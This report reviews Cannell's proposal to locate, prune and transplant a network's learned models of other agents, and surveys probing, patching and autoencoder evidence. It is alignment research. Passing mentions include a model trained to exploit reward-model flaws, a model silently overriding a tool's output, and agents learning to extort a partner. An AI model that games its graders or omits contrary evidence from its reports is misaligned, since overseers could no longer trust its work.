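# Finding a neural network's learned models of other agents and reusing them in a successor

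## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A neural network trained alongside other agents, or on text written by people, usually performs better if it can predict what they will do next. Good predictions depend on what they know, want and can do, so the network may learn this information during training. An *external agent* here is any agent other than the network under study, such as a partner in a game, a character in a story or a person typing questions. An *agent model* is whatever inside the network carries information about an external agent's beliefs, goals, abilities or values.

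In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) proposed that researchers find the models of other agents that one neural network has learned, extract them and build them into a later network, so that the later system acts for the good of others. Cannell ran a start-up at the time and had blogged on and off about neuroscience and AI safety since 2010. His post is about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. He takes alignment to be the degree to which one agent pushes the world in the direction other agents would push it if they could.

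### The problem and the proposed solution

Cannell thinks learning human values is the easy part of alignment, though most writing on the subject treats it as hard. If developers raise an AI system in a world where it has to cooperate and compete with other intelligent agents, it must predict their emotions, intentions and plans. Its world model, the internal machinery that predicts what happens next, will therefore include compact models of those agents and their goals. Developers get these models "for free", in his phrase, provided the social environment is right.

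Training does not give designers a way to refer to the network's model of other agents' goals. In an ordinary computer game, a programmer can write a variable called "partner's goal" and refer to it anywhere else in the code, but a trained network has no such labels. The neurons that track what others want could end up anywhere among billions, and they take shape only after some unknown amount of training. So nobody can specify in advance which neurons the system's own goals should connect to. Cannell calls this the "circuit grounding problem", and in the comments under a follow-up post, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he describes it as fundamental.

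He believes evolution met the same problem and solved it with crude inborn detectors, whose activity rises and falls together with that of the learned circuits they need to find. (He calls this proxy matching, and in the same comments rates it only his "current best vague guess" about the brain.) An engineer could try to copy the detectors behind human empathy, which respond to facial expressions, pupil dilation, blink rate and tone of voice. Cannell finds that route too complicated and suggests a shorter one:

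1. Train some initial agents, or only their world models, in a suitable simulated world.
2. Use interpretability tools, meaning tools for examining the inside of a network, to locate the circuits that represent the utility of external agents. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them.
3. Prune the network, so that little besides those circuits remains.
4. Use the remainder as a proxy in later agents.

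He writes that reusing learned circuits across agents in this way is "a power evolution never had". Below, *proxy* means the extracted agent model, and *successor* means the later network that developers train or build using the proxy.

The last step can be read in two ways. In the first, the proxy computes what other agents want and the successor acts on its output, so the proxy has to be accurate and stay accurate as the successor gets smarter. In the second, the proxy works like an inborn detector, helping to find the successor's own, better agent model, and is not used after that. Cannell's comparison with the brain favours the second reading. He notes that an inborn circuit only has to be good enough to distinguish its target from everything else in the network, much as a newborn's face detector responds to little more than a smiley face. A rough proxy might therefore be enough under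 this reading.

Cannell is also imprecise about what to extract. In the post, he refers to circuits for external agents' utility, but in a later comment, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), he refers to learned models of external agents and "their values/empowerment/etc". Empowerment is, roughly, how much an agent can influence its own future, and Cannell hopes it can stand in for values too intricate to capture.

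### The simulated worlds

Much of the post concerns the simulated worlds, which Cannell calls simboxes. The simplest would be a text adventure run by a language model, in which agents type commands and read descriptions of what happens. A richer one might look like Minecraft. Simboxes are mainly for testing finished agents. Developers would put them into situations where helping others requires a sacrifice, and human judges would score the agents' behavior. To keep the tests valid, the agents would grow up in low-technology or magical settings, without internet access or the concepts they would need to suspect they were in a simulation.

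The extraction proposal needs less than this. It needs a world with other agents whose goals matter to the learner, because otherwise the learner has no reason to model them. It also helps that the experimenters control the world. Cannell wants his judges to inspect the agents' internal states directly, and the same access would let researchers compare a network's representation of other agents' goals with those agents' actual goals, which no one can do with human beings.

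But a network raised in such a world learns to model that world's inhabitants. Peter McCluskey (2022), in *Blog post review*, presumes that these inhabitants would be less capable than humans but more capable than the characters in current video games. One reader replied under the review that a useful test would need inhabitants with humanlike minds, which developers would not have without first copying human minds into computers. This objection to the tests also applies to extraction, because a circuit that learned what simulated villagers want would have to keep working for people. Cannell would presumably answer that a system raised on human culture and language turns out humanlike. He argues for this at length, but many of his readers do not share the expectation.

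### What researchers look for inside a network

The second step relies on mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out the computations inside a trained network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, likens its rise to psychology's move from behaviourism, which studied only outward conduct, to cognitive neuroscience. This report repeatedly uses five of the field's terms, which an invented game can illustrate. In this game, a network steers a character around a grid. A partner collects either apples or berries, and the network earns points by opening the right gate for the partner. Nobody tells the network which fruit the partner is collecting.

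An *activation* is a number that a layer of the network computes while processing an input. At each move, the first layer turns the picture of the grid into a list of activations, and each later layer turns the previous layer's list into a new one. The fourth layer might produce 512 activations, and the fortieth of these might be 0.9 on one move and 0.1 on the next.

A *feature* is a property that the activations encode, such as "the partner is walking towards the apples". Features tend to appear as patterns across many numbers, and each pattern can be pictured as a direction in a space with 512 dimensions. A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Wikipedia's article *Mechanistic interpretability* lists this idea among the field's notable results of 2022. Superposition complicates Cannell's pruning step because the numbers that encode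 the partner's goal may also encode unrelated features, and pruning that keeps the goal would then keep some of those features too.

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues sequences that have occurred before. Researchers worked it out by studying toy language models with one and two attention layers (attention moves information between positions in a text). If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again, the circuit makes "Dalloway" the likely next word. One part tags every word with the word before it. A later part finds the earlier word whose tag matches the current word and copies it into the prediction. In the fruit game, a circuit might combine the partner's position and recent moves into an estimate of which fruit the partner wants. Cannell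 hopes to extract circuits of this second kind, which are likely to be much messier than the induction circuit.

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations. They record the 512 numbers over thousands of moves, note each time which fruit the partner was really after, and fit a formula such as

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b,

where the h's are the activations and the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b. A positive score means apples, a negative one berries. If the probe is right 95 per cent of the time on games it has not seen, the information is there in the activations. Whether the network does anything with it is a separate matter. The partner's goal may be readable merely because the partner's position is, with the probe doing the inference that the network never does.

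*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Researchers run the network twice, once with a partner who wants apples and once with a partner who wants berries. They copy some activations from the apple run into the berry run and let the network continue. If it now opens the apple gate, those activations influence its choice. If nothing changes, the probe probably found activations that don't affect the choice, or the network also keeps the same information elsewhere.

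### Reading wants from behaviour

Cannell's confidence that a network will learn others' goals comes from the psychological idea of *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about other people's mental states. For example, a child who sees her brother search the cupboard for biscuits, and knows that their father has moved them, understands that her brother has a false belief. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, from computer science, infers what an agent wants by finding a reward that would explain its behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that earns a given reward. Someone who sees a taxi driver take a longer route every day, avoiding the toll road, may conclude that the driver would rather save money than time.

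Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, reviews the proposal that the first can be formalised as the second. An observer carries a model of how beliefs and desires produce actions. To predict someone, the observer runs the model forwards with a guess at that person's beliefs and desires. To find out what the person thinks and wants, the observer runs it backwards. In the usual probabilistic form,

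P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires).

Suppose a woman walks past a nearby café to one further away. An observer starts with three equally likely explanations: she prefers the far café, she prefers the near one and thinks it is open, or she prefers the near one and thinks it is closed. If she would walk past with probability 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 under these explanations, then after seeing her do it the observer should give them probabilities of about 47, 5 and 47 per cent. The second explanation is now unlikely, but the first and third are still equally likely, although they differ on which café she prefers. The observer needs further evidence, such as what she does when she can see through the near café's window, to tell whether she walked past because of what she wants or what she believes.

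Cannell cites this work for a stronger claim, that theory of mind "is Inverse Reinforcement Learning (or subsumes it)". The formalism describes what a competent observer could compute. It does not establish that a network whose training rewards predicting another agent will compute it that way, with a separate internal representation of what that agent wants. In the fruit game, a network could do well with the rule of thumb that partners who turn left at the first corner need the apple gate. This rule predicts the partner without representing what the partner values.

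### Five claims in one

Cannell's four steps work only if each of the following is true:

1. Training among external agents, or on text by them, produces agent models.
2. Researchers can locate those models and show that the network uses them.
3. What they locate represents the other agent's values, and not merely its next move or its current beliefs.
4. The located part still works after someone cuts it out and moves it to another network.
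5. Developers can safely let it steer a successor, even when the successor is more capable than the network it came from.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Even if a probe reads a partner's goal perfectly, the relevant circuit may not work after being transplanted, and a successful transplant could just as easily transfer the left-turn rule as a value. The sections below examine the claims in turn.

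Cannell is most confident that agent models form. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* he finds it hard to accept that a general AI could lack models of itself and others. But the same post gives a reason to think these models may be hard to isolate. He argues that a mind learns most of what it knows about minds from itself, so it will use its self-model as the template for its models of others until it has enough evidence about an individual to form a separate one. Chess players, human and machine, predict an opponent's moves with the same machinery they use to choose their own. If networks work this way, they may have no separate circuit to extract for many external agents, and a researcher looking for another agent's goals could find the network's own instead.

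The early reviewers were friendly but unconvinced. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, called extraction "a perfectly good idea" and summed up the disagreement as Cannell saying maybe it will work and himself saying maybe it won't. He wanted a strong positive reason to expect success, mainly because a concept learned in familiar situations may extend badly to strange ones, which could make the successor unsafe. McCluskey thought the plan relied on optimistic assumptions about how transparent the network would be. He also doubted that a system's utility function would sit in one place where developers could easily change it.

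None of them had data to support their arguments. Cannell calls his plan a "design sketch", and the post reports no experiments. In the closest published work he mentions, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained agents to widen another agent's options in simple environments. Cannell points out that those agents had no complex learned world model, so there was no need to work out where in a network the other agent was represented. The evidence on how to do that comes mostly from experiments that other people ran for other reasons, on game-playing agents and language models. The language models are especially far from what he had in mind because they learn from internet text, which he wanted to keep out of the simulation.

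## When training gives a network a model of another agent

Cannell expects agent models to form as a by-product of training. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) tested a similar idea in a cooking game. The agents came to encode information about their partners, but how much they encoded depended heavily on whether that information was useful to them.

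### Partners who are fast at one job and slow at another

In Overcooked-AI, two players share a small kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. The two jobs are cooking, which means putting ingredients in the pot, and serving, which means fetching a bowl, filling it and carrying it to the counter. The researchers varied each partner's speed at each job by making it wait between actions. For example, a partner that waits one step between actions when cooking and nine when serving is good at cooking but bad at serving. The waits came from the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9} in training and {0, 2, 3, 8, 10} in testing.

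The learning agent never saw these numbers. It was a recurrent network, which carries a list of activations (its *hidden state*, here 128 numbers) from one step to the next that it can use as memory. It had an extra action that told the partner which job to do. It earned reward for soup and, early in training, for steps towards making soup, but not for predicting or describing its partner.

The team compared this agent with two others to see what drives partner modelling. They paired all three with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, with 20 episodes for each combination, and trained linear probes to read the partner's speed at each job from the agent's hidden state.

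| Agent | Partners in training | Can assign the partner's job | How well probes read partner speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Varied | Yes | Best |
| Single-partner | Always the same | Yes | Less well |
| No influence | Varied | No | Worst |

At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers, as expected, since the agent had not yet seen its partner act. Accuracy then rose in all three groups. The full version also delivered more soup than the single-partner agent or a network without memory, and it was better at giving each partner the job that partner did faster.

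The agents without influence probably encoded the least about their partners because they had little use for the information. An agent that assigns jobs needs to know its partner's speeds, because less soup gets made if it assigns them badly. An agent that cannot assign jobs can do reasonably well by reacting to the kitchen, such as by adding onions when the pot is empty, so remembering how fast its partner is earns little extra reward. In the appendix, when the researchers made the learning agent itself faster, it settled on a way of playing that took no account of its partner, which fits this explanation.

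The comparison is imperfect, though. The single-partner agents had never met partners of different speeds, so training could not have rewarded them for telling partners apart, yet probes read speed from them better than from the agents without influence. Some of this information is probably a side effect of seeing the kitchen, which looks different with a fast partner than with a slow one. The researchers also had to switch the partner's job halfway through for the agents without influence, so that these agents could see both jobs. Before the switch, they may have had little evidence about one of the two speeds, which could explain part of the gap.

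In a second experiment, the team replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. The agent's hidden states also shifted towards those it normally had with partners of the new type. So the agent keeps updating its estimate of its partner as it plays.

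The third experiment used "blind" agents, which observed only their own position, orientation and held item. Their partners only prepared ingredients, and varied in how often they acted at random. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for recurrent agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for networks without memory. The paper describes this as partner modelling but reports no probe results for the blind agents. The score could come from a fairly simple rule, such as taking over the ingredients whenever the pot stays empty for too long.

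The main gap for Cannell's purposes is that neither the paper nor its appendix reports any edit to the hidden state. The probes show that partner speed can be read from that state, and the job assignments suggest that the agent uses it, but no reported experiment changes the encoded speed to see whether the assignments change. The authors suggest transplanting a hidden state between episodes as future work. The probes were also tested on new episodes with the partners used to train them, which is a weaker test than using new partners. The analysis used the best of five training runs for each layout. The results come from one game, in which partners differ in ability but all want the same soup.

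A small follow-up study, the blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, looked at intentions instead, and did try editing the hidden state. Two agents had to reach separate goals through three corridors without colliding. By the fifth step, a probe could predict from one agent's hidden state which corridor the other was heading for, scoring 0.90 out of 1, up from chance at the start. But pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction did not redirect the agent. Both agents also shared the same weights, which the author considers a serious confound, so the evidence is thin.

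### Building the agent model in

Earlier work mostly avoided having to search a network for its model of other agents by giving it a dedicated part for modelling them. The best-known example is the ToMnet, introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018). It observes agents moving around a small grid and predicts what they will do, but doesn't act or have goals of its own.

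The ToMnet has three modules. A *character net* takes recordings of one agent's past episodes, turns each into a list of numbers and adds the lists up:

e_char = f(episode 1) + f(episode 2) + … + f(episode N).

A *mental state net* takes e_char and the current episode so far, and produces a second list, e_mental. A *prediction net* takes both lists and the current state of the grid, and outputs the probability of each possible next move. In some experiments it also predicts which object the agent will eventually take and which squares it will visit. The researchers trained all three modules together to make these predictions accurately.

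This makes it easy to locate what the ToMnet has learned about an agent's character, because information from past episodes can reach the prediction net only through e_char and whatever the mental state net derives from it. In one experiment, each grid held four objects, and each agent strongly preferred one of them. When e_char was limited to two numbers and plotted, agents with the same favourite object clustered together. This happened even when the ToMnet was trained only to predict the next move, so it had learned to represent preferences by learning to predict behaviour.

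The ToMnet could also distinguish an agent that preferred an object from one that took it because it was close. The researchers gave a fifth of the agents a high penalty for moving, so these agents generally took the nearest object. After observing an agent walk a long way to an orange object, the ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek orange objects from anywhere. It predicted a repeat choice with less confidence when the agent had taken the closest object.

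However, knowing where to look did not always make the contents readable. For a more varied population, which included agents without sight and agents without memory, the ToMnet did not train well with only two numbers in e_char. With eight, the researchers found it hard to see any structure. After they added a penalty on the amount of information in e_char, two dimensions separated the types of agent, two separated favourite objects, and four went unused. The readability that Cannell needs may therefore have to come partly from how developers train the network, and not just from better tools for inspecting it afterwards.

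Researchers still use this kind of design. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) describes an agent whose world model has one set of variables for the environment and another for a teammate, with the teammate variables trained to predict the teammate's actions. Developers who build this way avoid much of Cannell's circuit grounding problem, because they know in advance which variables to connect to. They still have to check that those variables hold the information they want, and that the rest of the network has not learned its own version of it.

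### Learning about people from records of what they did

A language model can predict text better if it infers what the writer is like. In chess, for example, strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating a player's skill helps predict the next move. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models only to predict the next character in text records of 16 million games between human players. The records included the moves but not the players' ratings.

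Karvonen then trained a probe to distinguish games by players with Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. On the larger model, the probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time. On a network of the same design with random weights, a probe was right 69.3 per cent of the time, so part of the signal is easy to pick up from the text of the game, but training the network raised the accuracy considerably.

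Unlike the Overcooked team, Karvonen also altered what he had found. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and called the difference a skill vector. He then added the vector to the activations or subtracted it while the model played against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. The larger model scored 69.6 per cent from a normal starting position without the vector. Subtracting the vector cut the score to 11.9 per cent, while adding it raised the score only slightly, to 72.3 per cent.

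Adding the skill vector had a much larger effect when games began with 20 random moves. The unaltered model scored 16.7 per cent from these positions, and the skill vector raised this to 43.2 per cent. Karvonen suggests that the model predicts more bad moves in these games because a position reached by random moves looks like the work of bad players. The probe's results support this explanation, since it classed 99.4 per cent of such games as low-skill.

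The chess model plays by predicting what the player would do, so how well it plays depends on its estimate of the player's strength. Cannell's suspicion that networks use the same machinery for themselves and for others looks plausible in this case.

Later work on Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves, supports the same conclusion. Maia-2 receives the player's rating as an input, so it doesn't need to infer it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found that the network still has the information needed for strong play when set to a low rating. They collected over a million positions where it blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96 per cent accurate at every rating. When the researchers retrained only the final layer on the correct moves, the share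 of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent.

So Maia-2 seems to imitate a weak player by using its own knowledge differently, rather than by containing a separate model of a player who knows less. Extracting the part that carries skill would then yield only a setting, without the chess knowledge it acts on. This setting is explicit in Maia-2's successor, Maia-3. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Maia-3 represents a rating as a weighted average of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong. A rating of 1200, for example, is 76 per cent weak and 24 per cent strong.

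The closest case to a network modelling an agent's goals, rather than its abilities, comes from Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained networks on recordings of agents that had to visit coloured squares in a particular order. The recordings contained what each agent saw and did, but no rewards and no labels for where it was going. A probe could still read the agent's current subgoal from the activations, and the probe's confidence grew as the agent's movements revealed more about the subgoal. In one analysis with four possible subgoals, accuracy jumped from 30 to about 50 per cent around the middle of the network.

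The researchers also tested whether they could steer the network by subgoal. They froze the network and trained a small add-on for each subgoal, which transformed the activations at one layer. Switching on the add-ons in the right order made the network complete longer sequences than any in its training data, in new orders, with a high success rate. This worked best near the middle of the network, although the probes could still read subgoals at the last layer, so probe accuracy alone could be a poor guide to where to intervene. Because the researchers used subgoal labels to train the add-ons to produce this behaviour, the add-ons' success is weaker evidence that the network ordinarily relies on what the probe reads. A subgoal is also only the agent's next destination, and the agent need not value it.

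### When a network has no need to model anyone

All of these cases fit one condition: a network models what it needs for its own task. There is some theory behind this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of as many as n steps. They suppose that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the probability that an action leads to some particular state, they prove that anyone who can query the agent's choices can estimate P with an error of at most

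√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Its choice shows which goal it is better able to achieve, and enough such choices give an estimate of the probability. When the true probability is 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 11 percentage points for n = 51 and about 5 for n = 201. Such an estimate is provably impossible for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action.

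A partner who always behaves the same way is part of the environment, so a competent agent's choices must reflect what that partner does. But the theorem does not distinguish the partner from the pots and counters, so it does not imply that the agent has a separate model of the partner. It recovers the information by querying the agent from outside, which does not show where in the network that information is stored. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world, whereas a partner's speed or goal is usually hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of that state.

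Agents often learn to succeed without modelling each other. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, built a game that seems to require such modelling. Four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose, and the whole group earns reward for accurate predictions. When all four learned together, they adopted conventions that made them predictable. Agents with neither observations nor memory scored 9.23, almost as much as the 9.97 of agents with both. These conventions failed when the researchers replaced two of the agents with partners that followed fixed rules, and the score of agents with both observations and memory fell from 9.97 to 4.80.

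The same kind of network did better when it had to track its partners. The researchers trained new agents alongside two fixed partners, which repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point in each episode. Recurrent agents now learned to track the cycles, and their actions depended much more on what they had seen and remembered. This matters for Cannell's simulated worlds, where agents would grow up together, because agents that can all adapt to one another may settle on shared habits instead of learning what the others are like.

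Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a similar role for varied partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Their agents played half their games against other learners and half against simple players with randomly chosen strategies, without being told which was which. The agents learned to work out the opponent's strategy during play and respond to it, and the learners came to cooperate with each other. When the researchers revealed the opponent's identity or removed the simple players, the agents learned to betray each other instead. The evidence is behavioural, since the researchers did not probe the networks. A new agent trained against one of these adaptive players learned to extort it, which suggests that modelling others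 need not lead to caring about them.

Training with varied partners is not always enough either. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on records of play with many partners in OvercookedV2, a harder version of the cooking game in which players see only part of the kitchen. With unfamiliar partners, the networks often did worse than random baselines and did not clearly improve as they saw more of a partner's behaviour. The partners differed in how they played, not only in speed, which may be why the result looks so much worse than that of Mon-Williams and colleagues. The benchmark measures performance, so the networks may still have encoded something about their partners and failed to use it.

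A network sometimes fails to learn what it needs for its task. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studied this without other agents, using tasks where reward depends on a hidden state that the network could infer from its inputs. In one task, the network had to make a string contain an even number of 1s while controlling only about half the symbols. A recurrent network could track the count perfectly when trained to report it. But when a weak learning algorithm trained it on reward alone, it did no better than random play, and a probe found no trace of the count, even after five times as much training. A stronger algorithm helped only partly.

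Giving the network clues about the hidden state helped more. In a harder counting task, Allchin added a signal that revealed the state a tenth of the time, and also trained the network to predict that signal. The network then reached 93 per cent of the best achievable reward, and the state became much easier to read from its activations. With the signal but not the extra training, it reached 90 per cent. Another agent's goal is similarly hidden, and the agent's behaviour can provide clues to it. This gives some reason to think that Cannell's option of training only a world model, which learns by prediction, would produce agent models more reliably than training on reward alone.

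The condition also limits what developers can extract from a network. The Overcooked agents had to represent how fast their partners were, but had no reason to represent what those partners valued. If developers want a network to learn what others value, they will have to train it on tasks where speed, skill and habit are not enough to predict what others do.

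## Methods for finding an agent model and testing that it is used

Probes could decode a partner's speed from the hidden state of the Overcooked agents, but no experiment showed that the agents used this information. Cannell's second step requires a network to both encode information about another agent and use it. If the network doesn't use it, nothing in training would keep that information accurate, and it would make a poor proxy. Researchers have several methods for finding such information and testing whether the network uses it, and some give much stronger evidence than others.

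### Probes

To fit a probe like the one in the invented fruit game, researchers turn its score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)),

and choose the weights that minimise the average of

loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

where y is 1 for apples and 0 for berries.

A probe's accuracy is easy to inflate. Successive moves in a game look almost identical, so a probe can get one move right by having memorised the move before it. Allchin avoided this by keeping all the steps of an episode on the same side of the split between training and test data. For agent models it makes sense to go further and hold back whole partners, because a probe may otherwise recognise a familiar partner and recall its fruit. Uneven labels are another problem. If 80 per cent of partners want apples, a probe that always answers "apples" is right 80 per cent of the time. Allchin corrects for this with

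recovery = (accuracy − majority share) / (1 − majority share),

so an accuracy of 90 per cent would mean a recovery of only 0.5 in this case.

The probe may also be doing the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. They suggest training the same kind of probe on random labels. If the real task is naming parts of speech, for example, every distinct word gets a random tag, which the probe can only learn by memorising a table of words. The comparison gives

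selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels.

On this task, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one reason to keep probes simple.

Researchers can also design control labels to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by reading only a state's position in the chain. One set of controls shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept position as informative as before. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance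 and 1 is perfect. In the fruit game, the equivalent control would shuffle the fruit labels among moves where the partner stands on the same square.

Selectivity can mislead, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The measure relies on the activations containing nothing that helps predict random labels, but if they preserve each word's identity, a probe can use that to look up the word's random tag. Training the same probe on the network's raw input is a useful extra check, because if it does just as well, the network may have added nothing.

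Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is there to read.

### Activation patching

Patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call the inputs to these runs the source and the base, and call the patch an interchange intervention. One common way to score the result is

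effect = (patched output − base output) / (source output − base output),

where the output might be how strongly the network prefers the apple gate to the berry gate. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means that the network now behaves as it would on the source input.

If the partner stands on different squares in the two games, the patch may carry over the partner's position as well as the fruit it wants. A better pair has the same board but different earlier moves, so that only the history reveals which fruit the partner wants. Patches can also put the network into states it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses this problem.

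A patch can also fail because the researcher copied the wrong activations. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive number means "true".

Suppose a researcher believes that h₁ stores the first input. On inputs (0, 1), the output is −1.2, or false. On inputs (1, 1), h₁ is 0.60. Copying that value into the first run should act like changing the first input to 1, which would make the output true. But the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still false. The network stores the first input across both neurons, as 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂. Copying that combination while leaving the perpendicular direction unchanged gives an output of 0.08, which is true.

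### Searching for the right directions

In a network with 512 activations per layer, nobody can find such combinations by hand. *Distributed alignment search*, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds them automatically. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might be following. In the fruit game this could be "work out the fruit from the partner's moves, then open the matching gate". The algorithm predicts what should happen if someone exchanges the fruit between two games. The search then looks for a subspace in which an exchange has that effect. Each exchange has the form

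h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. Gradient descent adjusts the subspace until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The share of exchanges that match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method so that it also learns how many dimensions the subspace needs.

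This is stronger evidence than a single successful patch, because the algorithm has to predict the result of many different exchanges. But it only tests algorithms that somebody has thought of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of approach "what-then-where", in which researchers choose the algorithm first and then look for it in the network.

A perfect score can still leave doubt about what the subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues reached 100 per cent on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences differed by one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The subspace seemed to encode the relation between the two words, but it turned out to have two parts, each encoding the identity of one word. Similarly, a subspace that seems to encode "the partner wants apples" might encode only the partner's path and the position of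 the apples, with later layers inferring what the partner wants. This difference would matter a great deal to anyone who planned to cut out the subspace.

### Searching without a hypothesis

Circuit discovery starts from a behaviour and looks for the parts of the network that produce it. In the simplest version, researchers remove one part at a time, by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and keep the parts whose removal spoils the behaviour. They can also remove a single direction d of length one:

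h_new = h − (h · d)d.

Testing every part of a large network this way takes a lot of computation, so attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effects:

effect ≈ (new value − old value) × (change in output per unit change in the activation).

The result is a graph of which parts influence which, and by how much. The estimate can be poor for large changes. Both approaches can also miss backups, because removing one of two parts that do the same job may change nothing.

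In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an attribution graph to explain why Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 gave an answer that differed from its tool's output. A user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The graph suggested that the model had already computed the answer while reading the question, and that features for "ends in 91" outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

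The features in that graph came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with almost all of the f's equal to zero.

Training the autoencoder requires no labels. After training, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate each feature most and guesses what the feature stands for. This could help researchers find agent models they had not thought to probe for, but the dictionary can lack features for some concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the automated graders used in training. The autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. In the fruit game, a dictionary might similarly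 have features for a partner's moves but none for the partner's goal.

### Decoders that answer in words

Some newer methods train a language model to describe activations in words. The best known is LatentQA (Pan and colleagues, 2024). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, describes the procedure. Researchers give a network a prompt that sets up a known property, such as a goal or a persona, and record its activations. Another language model writes questions and answers about that property. The researchers then train a decoder, usually a copy of the original network, to answer the questions from the activations. Someone could then ask the decoder, "What does the other player want?"

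The decoder may work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using factual questions from earlier evaluations of such decoders. On Llama 3.1, a decoder trained by the LatentQA method averaged 64 per cent, the same as the ordinary model given only the original text. On another model, the decoder scored 61 per cent and the text-only version 68. The researchers could often reconstruct the text from the activations, so a decoder might be recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

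To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a network on biographies of invented people with invented attributes. The network learned the attributes, but the decoder got every question about them wrong. They then taught the decoder about invented people that the network had never encountered, and the decoder correctly answered between 12 and 45 per cent of the questions, depending on the attribute. A decoder that reported only what the network had learned should have answered none correctly. A decoder with a good theory of mind could therefore give a convincing account of a partner's goals even when the network it describes has no model of the partner.

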